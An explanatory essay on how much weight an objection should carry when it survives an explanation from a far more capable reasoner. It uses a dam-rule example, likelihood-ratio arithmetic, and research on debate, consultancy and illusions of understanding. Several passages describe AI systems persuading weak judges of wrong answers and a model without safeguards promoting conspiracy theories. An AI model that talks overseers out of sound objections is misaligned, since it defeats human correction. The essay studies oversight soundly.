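# Whether an objection that survives explanation is evidence of error across a large capability gap

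## What it means for an objection to survive an explanation

An objection survives an explanation when the person who raised it still holds it after hearing the reasons for the claim. Between people of similar ability, an objection that survives a good explanation is some evidence against the claim, because a competent listener would probably have accepted a sound one. The objection is much harder to interpret when the explainer is far more capable than the listener, since the claim may be wrong or the listener may simply have been unable to follow the explanation. Philosophers have long asked how a layperson should treat an expert. AI researchers now face a more acute form of the problem because they expect people to supervise systems that reason better than people do.

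The *stronger reasoner* makes a claim and explains it, and the *weaker reasoner* objects to the claim or judges it. The *capability gap* is the difference between them in information, concepts, and the amount of reasoning each can do. A *surviving objection* is one the weaker reasoner still holds after the explanation.

### The reservoir and the engineer

A dam that both supplies a town with water and protects it from floods has to balance stored water for summer against empty space for storms. The old operating manual for Lake Mendocino in California required operators to release water to make room for the next storm whatever the forecast, according to UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir*. After several years of trials under temporary exemptions, a revised manual made forecasts part of the standing rules in October 2025.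 It lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) in the flood space when forecasts indicate that this is safe. AI is already used in this kind of work in the Chinese city of Ningbo, where a forecasting model recommends releases every five minutes and human dispatchers adjust them, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026).

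Suppose that at another dam, an AI system recommends replacing an old fixed rule with one based on forecasts. The system claims that the new rule will store more water for the summer without making the town more likely to flood. An engineer who has run the dam for twenty-five years objects that it will raise the flood risk. US Army Corps of Engineers policy partly supports her caution. It has allowed operators to plan with forecasts since 2016, but still ties releases to observed conditions as far as practicable (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*).

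In the first round, the system shows her that forecasters see large storms coming five days ahead and that the gates can empty the flood space in three days. She answers that forecasts fail. The system then reports that it simulated several million winters, with forecast errors as large and as frequent as those on record, and that the town flooded no more often than under the old rule. She asks about two storms arriving back to back. In the third round, the system explains what the rule does in that case and why the reservoir still has room. She reads the explanation twice and still objects.

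### How a capability gap blocks an explanation

Part of the gap between the engineer and the system is information. The system has forty years of gauge readings and forecasts, and she has read only a small part of them. An explanation can close this part of the gap by giving her the material, provided she has time to take it in. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a gap of this kind. People who had not read a science-fiction story were asked questions about it, while the experts arguing over the answer had the whole text and could quote short passages, up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. The paper notes that with unlimited rounds the experts could have revealed the entire story, which would have closed the gap. With only a few rounds, the listener depends on somebody else's selection and cannot compare it with the whole. The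 engineer may also know something the system doesn't, such as that one gate jams in cold weather, because nobody ever entered it in a database.

Concepts are harder to convey. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for ideas that guide AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, but that do not appear in human games. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to begin regrouping on the queen's side. Four leading grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying positions like this one, so people can learn at least some of these concepts. But the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and they learned from examples, so the researchers did not have to put the concepts into words.

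A listener who lacks a concept usually understands the explanation through the nearest concept she has, without noticing that anything is missing. Suppose the engineer thinks of flood safety as a volume of empty space, while the system compares how much warning a storm gives with how much time the gates need. Every chart that shows a fuller reservoir in January then reinforces her fear. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a historical case. Early astronomers saw that the stars stay the same size all year, but this didn't settle whether the earth or the sun was at the centre, because both sides took it as confirmation. Those who put the earth there reasoned that the stars were always equally far away, while those who put the sun there held that the stars were too distant for the earth's orbit to make a visible difference.

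The remaining obstacle is quantity. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day. Even if every step were easy, no one could keep the whole argument in mind, and a reader who gave up on page 400 would have learned nothing about whether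 the theorem is true. The engineer is in a similar position with several million simulated winters, because she can look only at a few of them or at a summary.

Experiments do not always separate these obstacles. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separates questions where only the stronger AI has the source text from questions in mathematics or logic, where both sides have the same material but differ in skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ranks its AI models by overall benchmark results, partly because a broad measure also includes abilities such as persuasion. A sufficiently persuasive system can make an objection go away without answering it.

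### Four situations that look the same from outside

The minutes of the meeting will record that the engineer still objects. That sentence could describe any of four quite different situations.

She may have a *located objection*, one that names the step, premise or case where the argument fails. She might say, "You assume the gates empty the flood space in three days. In a big storm driftwood blocks the second gate, and it takes six." If she is right, the space can't be emptied within the five days' warning that the forecasts give, which undermines the argument. Someone can check her claim in the dam's logbooks. She could be mistaken, since the three-day figure may already allow for driftwood. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) list several moves open to a person questioning an AI system's argument, each of which gives the system something definite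 to answer: she can challenge a premise, demand support for an inference, propose a counterexample, or ask for a test that can be run.

Or she may say, "I have been through every step and I can't fault any of them. I still think this rule will put water in the town." This is an *unlocated objection*, the belief that an argument is wrong somewhere, held by someone who can't say where. It shouldn't be dismissed quickly. Twenty-five years at a dam may teach a person to recognise danger well before she can describe it, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that an answer can have a flaw "too subtle for the human to detect". But a person who merely dislikes the conclusion could say the same words just as sincerely.

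The engineer may also simply fail to follow the explanation. She cannot say how the simulation treats back-to-back storms, or she restates the system's argument as one it never made. She may not realize this, and may even point confidently to a faulty step that exists only in her own reconstruction. Sometimes she will know that she is lost and ask for help. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, a question that only seeks clarification does not count as evidence about the claim, though it can guide later checks.

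The last possibility is that the engineer accepts every number the system gives and still objects. Suppose the town floods less often under the new rule, but the rare flood is much deeper. The system counts floods and reports that the risk has fallen. The engineer would put up with wet cellars every few years to avoid one night on which people drown, so she says the risk has risen. No simulation can settle this, because the dispute is about what should count as risk. Designers of such systems have to take a position on that question whether they notice or not. *MARLIN* (2025), a design for AI control of connected reservoirs, balances safety, supply, ecology and efficiency. Its safety term counts the time steps in which a reservoir's water stands above a safe level and multiplies them by a weight for populated areas, so a centimetre too much gets the same penalty as two metres too much. Someone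 who rejects this formula has not found a factual mistake in the system's calculation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) states that disagreement "need not indicate an error", and recommends inquiry where a fact is uncertain, deliberation between competing proposals, and negotiation where interests conflict.

Objections often combine several complaints. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof put technical validity above clarity and understanding, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The association named no faulty step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' checks answer the second complaint but have no bearing on the first, which is about what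 mathematics is for.

### Who is asking

What the engineer's objection is worth depends partly on who has to act on it.

The AI system has to decide whether to reconsider the rule. It already had all its reasons for the rule before the engineer spoke, so it has learned only that a competent engineer has heard them and is still unconvinced. It should compare how likely this outcome is if the rule is flawed with how likely it is if the rule is sound but hard to explain. The ratio of these two probabilities is called a likelihood ratio. The system does not know how much of the explanation she understood.

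The engineer has to decide whether to yield. She knows what she understood, but she cannot easily judge how much she missed, or how many unfamiliar steps lie between what she knows and the system's conclusion, which some writers call the inferential distance. Spotting the flaw in a bad argument may feel the same to her as misreading a good one. If she is right and yields, perhaps nobody else will raise the point before the flood.

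The water agency's board must approve or reject the rule, but its members cannot follow either side's reasoning in detail. They can look at track records and at how each side answered the other. They could also adopt a standing policy of siding with the better reasoner, a form of epistemic deference, but then they would have no need to hear from the engineer.

The engineer might be right to give way while the system is right to run its calculation again, because a second run takes little effort and a flood would do serious damage.

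### Why it matters, and how researchers study it

Carro and colleagues observe that existing methods for making AI systems behave as intended depend on human feedback. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that institutions are already beginning to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. Much of what people can do about a mistaken system is object to it. If weaker reasoners object just as often to sound claims as to flawed ones, their objections carry no information and cannot correct a far more capable decision-maker. Giving the engineer a veto would not help, because she would block good rules and bad ones at the same rate. But treating every surviving objection as proof of error would rule out anything true that is hard to explain, including the Riemann proof. It therefore matters a great deal whether some ways of arguing lead people to object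 more often to flawed claims than to sound ones, and researchers have concentrated on two candidates.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The traveller may have thought of neither point, but can weigh both once they are raised. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. At the dam, a second system as able as the first would attack the new rule, and it might find the driftwood problem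 that the engineer could only sense. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from another technique also called debate, in which several AI models discuss a question and take a majority vote.

*Consultancy*, the comparison method, uses one AI system and no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it with a single expert who argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. They assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of an adviser who has learned to sound right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* objects that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never endorse. Kenton and colleagues also test "open" consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side, to see how easily an AI system that has settled on a wrong answer can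 persuade a weaker judge to accept it. Without an opponent, the judge has little protection against a skilled advocate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Anyone who questions a single chatbot about its answer is in roughly the judge's position, as Zhang and colleagues remark, and so was the engineer during her three rounds.

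The *judge* is the weaker party who hears the arguments and decides. Judges can be people or AI models less capable than the ones arguing. Carro and colleagues used both, and asked each judge for an answer and a confidence level before and after the debate. Michael and colleagues had their judges state probabilities as they went along and gave them a small penalty for every extra round, so that they did better to stop once further argument seemed unlikely to help. Unlike the engineer, a judge has no prior stake in the dispute, though many judges start with an opinion. In a consultancy experiment, the nearest thing to a surviving objection is a final verdict against the answer the consultant defended. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count how often such verdicts are right.

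## How to work out what a surviving objection is worth as evidence

The engineer still objects after three explanations, and the water agency's board has to decide how strongly her objection suggests that the rule is flawed. To do that, it needs two probabilities. The *comprehension rate*, c, is the probability that she follows the explanation of a sound rule and drops her objection. The *false-persuasion rate*, m, is the probability that the explanation of a flawed rule persuades her to drop it.

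If the rule is sound, her objection survives with probability 1 − c. If the rule is flawed, it survives with probability 1 − m. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio of a surviving objection:

(1 − m) / (1 − c)

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the rule, and a ratio below 1 is evidence for it. The ratio is above 1 exactly when c is greater than m, which means explanations remove objections to sound rules more often than they remove objections to flawed ones.

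By Bayes' theorem, the board multiplies its odds of a flaw by this ratio. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, so a ratio of 8 makes the odds 8 to 99, or about 7.5%. The result also depends on the starting chance, so a board that began at 20% would end at 67% with the same ratio.

### Three cases at the reservoir

Suppose the board puts the chance of a flaw at 1% after the engineer objects but before the system replies. In 10,000 disputes like this one, the rule would be flawed in 100 and sound in 9,900.

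Suppose first that the gap is small. The system's argument is about how fast the gates empty the flood space, which is the engineer's own subject. She follows nine sound explanations in ten (c = 0.9), and a flawed one persuades her one time in five (m = 0.2). Her objection survives in 80 of the flawed cases and 990 of the sound ones. It is therefore 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely to survive when the rule is flawed as when it is sound, and about 7.5% of the 1,070 surviving objections are to flawed rules. The rule is still probably sound, but few boards would adopt a flood rule with that chance of a flaw without reviewing it again.

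When the gap is large, the argument rests on several million simulated winters and on a way of thinking about warning times that the engineer has never used. She follows few sound explanations (c = 0.15), and flawed ones rarely persuade her either (m = 0.1). Her objection survives in 90 of the 100 flawed cases and 8,415 of the 9,900 sound ones. The ratio of these survival rates is 0.9/0.85, about 1.06, so the chance of a flaw rises from 1% to 1.06%. The board learns almost nothing from her objection, although she is as competent and sincere as before.

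Her resistance to bad arguments cannot make the objection strong evidence here. Even if no flawed explanation ever fooled her (m = 0), the ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − c), so if an objector follows half of all sound explanations (c = 0.5), her continued objection can at most double the odds of a flaw.

In the third case, the system is very good at producing explanations that people like, but its real reasons for sound rules are long and unfamiliar. When a rule is flawed, the system can often give a simpler and more pleasing explanation. The engineer drops her objection to only a fifth of the sound rules (c = 0.2) but to three fifths of the flawed ones (m = 0.6). The objection survives in 40 flawed cases and 7,920 sound ones, so the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of a flaw falls to 0.5%. Her surviving objection is now evidence that the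 rule is sound, because the system would probably have talked her out of it if the rule were flawed.

When a single consultant argued before AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges who started with the right answer and rose only from 11% to 21% among those who started with the wrong one.

### What it is worth when the objector gives in

The same reasoning applies if the engineer drops her objection. She does so with probability m when the rule is flawed and c when it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is m/c. The table gives both outcomes for the three cases, each starting from a 1% chance of a flaw.

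| Case | c | m | Ratio if the objection survives | Chance of a flaw | Ratio if she drops it | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 | 7.5% | 0.22 | 0.22% |
| Large gap | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.06% | 0.67 | 0.67% |
| Persuasive explainer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3 | 2.9% |

With the persuasive explainer, agreement should worry the board more than dissent. The board's final figures for the two outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original 1%, so dissent and agreement can't both confirm the rule. Anyone who says "of course she still objects, true ideas are hard to explain" and counts that in the rule's favor should therefore become more worried when people are won over.

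The value of an agreement depends mostly on m, the chance that the listener accepts a flawed explanation. However well the listener understands, agreement can improve the odds that the rule is sound by a factor of at most 1/m. Suppose an auditor follows only 15% of sound explanations but is fooled by only 1% of flawed ones. Her agreement is fifteen times as likely if the rule is sound as if it is flawed, while her refusal is only about 1.16 times as likely if the rule is flawed as if it is sound. A board that can find such a person should give her agreement much more weight than her refusal.

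The engineer's temperament also affects the two outcomes unequally. Suppose that in the small-gap case she gives up 30% of the time whatever the merits of the rule, out of politeness or because it is late. This reduces the number of surviving objections to sound and flawed rules by the same proportion, so the ratio for a surviving objection remains 8. But her agreement becomes weaker evidence, with its ratio moving from 0.22 to 0.47. If instead she keeps objecting 30% of the time whatever she hears, the ratio for her agreement stays at 0.22 and the ratio for a surviving objection falls from 8 to about 2.3.

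*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71% when arguing for the false one. Human persuaders succeeded 59% and 34% of the time. If these percentages can roughly stand in for c and m, being convinced by a language model has a ratio of 0.88, which makes it almost useless as evidence, and being convinced by a person has a ratio of 0.58.

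### Refusing to be argued out of a view

Many people keep a belief after losing the argument about it, and this can be rational. The blogger Scott Alexander named this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). In a later version, *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks broke the cycle. They explained Noah's flood by the fall of Atlantis, a change in the earth's orbit or a meteor strike, and each seemed to have proved their explanation.

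Those theories exclude one another, so at most one could be true, and nearly every one that convinced Alexander was false. So m was about as high as c. When the two are equal, m/c is 1 and being convinced is no evidence for or against a theory. Alexander likewise concludes that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and the correct Bayesian response is to keep one's prior opinion. On ancient history, that meant siding with the professors of archaeology.

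*Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* argues for this more generally. A person facing a controversial question can accept the experts' conclusion, weigh the arguments personally, or give up on finding the answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend weighing the arguments, but the paper argues that the other two options usually do better at gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. The paper's advice is sensible for Velikovsky's readers. It helps the engineer much less, because the most capable expert available to her is the system whose claim is in dispute, and deferring to it would just mean accepting the rule.

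Some philosophers go further and hold that an amateur can keep her knowledge where an expert would lose it. A layperson who cannot find the mistake in a statistical argument has little reason to change her mind, since a misleading argument would look flawless to her too. A statistician who found no mistake would have to take the argument seriously. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowledge in this way. The likelihood ratio supports a limited version of the idea. Ignorance helps only when it brings m close to c, which is plausible for an unfamiliar statistical technique but much less so for a claim about how long it takes to open a gate.

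Experts normally have the opposite experience. Bad arguments in their own field seldom fool them, so they are right to treat being convinced as a sign of truth, and much of science depends on their changing their minds when an argument convinces them. A persuasive enough AI system could fool experts too, which would raise m for them and give them the same reason as everyone else to stop listening.

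Current AI systems are quite good at persuading laypeople of false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. In the first of their four experiments, with 1,092 participants and a model stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, yet on average the model was about as persuasive arguing for them as against them. However, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A complete change of mind may therefore be better evidence that the model is right than a slight softening.

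If someone never drops an objection, whatever the explanation, her c and m are both zero, so the ratio for her surviving objections is exactly 1. The policy protects her from bad arguments, but nobody else can learn anything from the fact that she is still unconvinced. Alexander worries that this defence also prevents discoveries. People who lack it are more likely to end up as homeopaths or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. On balance, Alexander is glad the defence exists, as a "social safety valve".

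### Raising an objection and keeping it

So far the 1% has described the board's view after the engineer objected. Her objection is itself separate evidence, and its likelihood ratio is how often she objects to flawed rules divided by how often she objects to sound ones.

Suppose that over her career she has objected to 60% of the flawed proposals she saw and 20% of the sound ones. Her objection then has a ratio of 3 before any explanation. If the board's 1% dates from before she spoke, her objection should first raise it to about 2.9%. If the objection then survives the explanation, the board multiplies the 3 by the ratio for survival. With the small gap, the combined ratio is 24 and the chance of a flaw is nearly 20%. With the large gap, the combined ratio is about 3.2 and the chance is 3.1%. With the persuasive explainer, the combined ratio is 1.5 and the chance is 1.5%, still a little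 above the original 1%.

When the gap is large, the board should go on giving her objection the weight it had on the first day. Her failure to follow the explanation is almost no further evidence that the rule is flawed, but it is also no reason to ignore her objection. Whatever made her object to flawed rules three times as often as to sound ones was already affecting her judgment before the system began to explain, and it may not depend on understanding the simulation at all.

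It should also avoid counting her objection again every time she repeats it. Suppose she objects after each of three explanations. If she failed to follow the first because she lacked a concept, and the next two relied on the same concept, she was almost certain to object again whether or not the rule was sound. Her second and third objections therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1.

An objection can also be uninformative the first time she raises it. If she objects to every change in the manual, her objection to this one gives the board no information, and the system, which may have her record, could have predicted it. But any checkable fact she mentions, such as a jammed gate, is still useful evidence however often she complains.

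### Ten objectors

Suppose ten engineers write to the agency because they have heard the explanation and still object. If each has a c of 0.25 and an m of 0.1, each surviving objection has a ratio of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. One such objection barely changes the chance of a flaw, but the ratios of ten independent objections multiply to 1.2 to the tenth power, about 6.2, which raises that chance from 1% to 5.9%.

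The number is that large because none of the ten engineers dropped the objection. If the rule were sound and the engineers were independent, we would expect two or three to drop it. All ten would keep it only about 6% of the time, compared with 35% if the rule were flawed.

Suppose instead that all ten trained at the same school, think of flood safety as a volume of empty space, and fail to follow the explanation for that reason. If one fails, they all do. If the rule is sound, all ten still object 75% of the time, as often as one of them would alone. The ratio for the whole letter is 1.2, and the chance of a flaw is 1.2%.

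Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets out the principle behind this for a novice who sees several experts agree. The second expert's opinion adds evidence only if it was more likely to match the first when the first was right than when the first was wrong. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes therefore adds nothing. Neither does someone who follows the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the case of the letter, the second engineer's objection adds evidence against the rule only if, given that the first engineer held out, the second was more likely to hold out if the rule was flawed than if it was sound.

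Several opinions can count as one even if nobody copied anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may all have discovered it separately. When they all look at one chicken and call it male, the chance that they are right is still 90%, because they all make the same mistakes. Under Barnett's test, opinions count as one if an outsider who knew the first could have predicted the others with certainty. That is true of the ten engineers from the same school, even if they have never met.

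Philosophers still argue about how general the principle is. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, holds that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related objection from Jennifer Lackey, that someone who adopts another person's opinion after checking it, or that person's reliability, does add support. Barnett agrees where the check could have turned out differently. This seems right for the letter too. An engineer adds evidence if he checked the gate logbooks before signing and would have refused had the times looked normal, but not if he would have signed anything a colleague gave him.

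Real groups usually fall between these extremes, and the letter's true ratio lies between 1.2 and 6.2. Rather than collecting more signatures from the same school, the agency could learn more by consulting people likely to misunderstand in different ways, such as a hydrologist, a statistician and the mechanic who maintains the gates.

It should also find out who did not sign. With these values of c and m, an engineer who changes her mind has a ratio of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and it takes about five holdouts to offset her. Suppose ten independent engineers heard the explanation and two changed their minds. The eight holdouts contribute a combined ratio of 4.3, and the other two bring it down to 0.69. Together, the ten responses are slight evidence for the rule, although a letter signed by the eight would suggest the opposite.

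### How far to trust the numbers

It is easier to estimate c than m. The agency can estimate c from its own files by looking up old rules that proved sound and counting how many of the people who objected were satisfied by the explanation. To estimate m, it needs flawed rules. If only 1% are flawed, 500 past disputes will include about five, which is far too few. The agency could give the engineers rules with deliberate mistakes in them, but a planted mistake may be easier to notice than one the system missed.

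A small error in c matters most where the objection is most informative. With m at 0.2, raising c from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ratio from 8 to 16, and lowering c from 0.9 to 0.8 halves it to 4. In the large-gap case, even doubling c would only raise the ratio from 1.06 to about 1.29. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that an objection is uninformative, but much less confident about the exact strength of an informative one.

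The rates also vary with the kind of objection, so an average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the engineer's objections concern gate times, where the small-gap figures apply, and half concern the simulation, where the large-gap figures apply. Averaging gives c = 0.525 and m = 0.15, for a ratio of about 1.8, which is far too low for an objection about the gates and too high for one about the simulation. If the engineer's objection is about values, explaining the forecasts won't change her mind whether the system's calculations are right or wrong, so her persistence has a ratio of about 1 as evidence of a miscalculation.

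The rates also depend on the explainer. When Costello and colleagues told a model with its normal safeguards to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by about two thirds less when arguing for them, while its success in arguing against them hardly changed. The same people would have had a much lower m with one explainer than with another, so figures from one AI system may not hold for its successor.

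Two reasonable board members can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same meeting. Oktar and colleagues describe the general pattern. If one person believes a source tends to be right and another believes it tends to be wrong, the same statement moves them in opposite directions, and further statements drive them further apart. At the dam, one member thinks the engineer understands these matters and uses the small-gap figures. The other thinks the system could talk almost anyone out of a sound objection and uses the figures for a persuasive explainer. After one surviving objection, the first member puts the chance of a flaw at 7.5% and the other puts it at 0.5%. After a second, independent one, their estimates are 39% and 0.25%. Hearing from more engineers will not bring them to agree until they know how much of the explanation the first engineer understood.

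## Testing whether the objector followed the explanation

Asking the engineer is the quickest way to find out whether she followed the explanation, but the board should give her answer little weight because people misjudge how much they have understood. Explainers also misjudge how much they have explained.

### Inferential distance

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea of inferential distance in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). It is the number of steps or concepts a listener still lacks, and Yudkowsky argues that people expect it to be about one step. He traces this expectation to the small bands in which humans evolved, where there was no writing and everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis only had to say where it was, because everyone already knew what water was for. In such a band, a person who said something with no obvious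 support was probably a liar or a fool. Scientific conclusions may now lie a hundred steps from common knowledge, but listeners still react as if one step should be enough.

Explainers therefore go back one step when they need to go back two or more. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument because he has learned how often simple theories have succeeded in physics. Someone who doesn't know that history finds it only mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist is so sure of it. The biologist then concludes that non-scientists are idiots. Telling the listener that she is a dozen steps from understanding the argument only sounds condescending.

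The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and the essay offers no data for it. But explainers could underestimate the distance for more ordinary reasons, such as assuming that other minds work much like their own. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, also count explainers' belief that they have been understood among the common illusions of scientific work. At the dam, the system answered the question about back-to-back storms by describing what the rule would do. It needed to start further back, with the idea that safety depends on how a storm's warning time compares with the time the gates need.

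The same distance misleads listeners. When the engineer notices a jump in the system's argument, she can't tell whether the missing step is false or is one that every specialist takes for granted. She does better to ask for the step than to assume that the gap is in her own knowledge. Whoever made a sound argument can usually supply it, and then she has something definite to check. Assuming that the gap is her own works well in fields where the experts are usually right, but a reader who did so with everyone would have no grounds for rejecting Velikovsky's arguments.

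### How well people judge their own understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised the standard experiment, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

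Later researchers found the same illusion in children and in adult experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. A sense of power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

One likely cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The engineer could probably learn to run the new rule in a day, and might then feel that she understood why it was safe. Learners also seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone is explaining things to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion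 of Understanding*.

The people in these experiments did not object to what they were asked to explain. An objector might make the opposite error and call an argument incomprehensible because she dislikes its conclusion. In either case, the board should have her write out how the rule works before asking how well she understands it.

### Three tests and how each can fail

The simplest test is to have the engineer restate the argument until the system accepts her version. However, she may be able to pass with only a good memory. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes mathematics students who can state the formal definition of a limit but can't build a proof from it or decide whether a given function satisfies it. The system may also grade unfairly, because it is defending its own rule and could reject any restatement that makes the rule look bad. To guard against this, the board could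 mix her restatement with others written by engineers who accept the rule, remove the names and verdicts, and have the system grade them all.

The board could also ask her to predict what the argument implies in new cases. Suppose it describes two winters. In the first, the reservoir is high and forecasters see a large storm five days ahead. In the second, the reservoir is a metre lower, but forecasters see an equally large storm only one day ahead. If she has followed the system's argument, she will call the second winter more dangerous, because the gates need about three days' warning and there is only one. She will choose the first if she thinks of safety as empty space in the reservoir. The board must ask what follows from the system's argument, because otherwise she may reasonably answer with her own view.

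People can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how, when asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable, Isaac Newton calculated the right answer but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. A good test case is therefore one where the most likely misreading leads to a different answer than the correct reading, as in the two winters.

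The third test uses a planted error. The board takes a similar argument about another reservoir, where she has nothing at stake, and makes a second copy with a mistake in it, such as treating forecast errors on successive days as independent when a forecast that is wrong on Monday is often wrong on Tuesday too. She reads both copies without knowing which is flawed. Of the three tests, this one most directly measures whether she rejects bad arguments of this kind and accepts good ones, which is what the board wants to know. The sound copy is essential because someone who objects to everything will object to every flawed argument. But she might catch the mistake from a surface clue, such as a total that doesn't add up, or miss one so subtle that specialists would miss it too. And being able to follow arguments of this kind doesn't prove that she followed the original.

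A single test may not be enough when few people understand the explanation. Suppose 100 engineers hear it and 15 follow it. A test that passes 90% of those who followed and 20% of those who didn't will pass about 14 of the first group and 17 of the second, so fewer than half of those who pass understood the argument. If those who pass take a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, about 12 who understood and 3 who didn't will remain, so roughly four in five understood. Restatement and the planted error make a good pair because memory helps much more with restatement.

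The board should test the engineers who agreed with the rule as well as those who objected, since agreement without understanding may be equally weak evidence. If an objector passes and still objects, the board has reason to move from the large-gap ratio of about 1.06 toward the small-gap ratio of 8. If she fails, her first objection keeps its original weight, and the system can use her wrong answers to find the step it should go back to.

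### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the prediction test to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The researchers first had to find something that AlphaZero had learned and the players had not.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with an inferior line, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

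v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along the inferior one. In other words, the pattern had to be at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also kept the vector sparse, with most of its entries at zero, to leave out irrelevant information. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

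Next they tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept's vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

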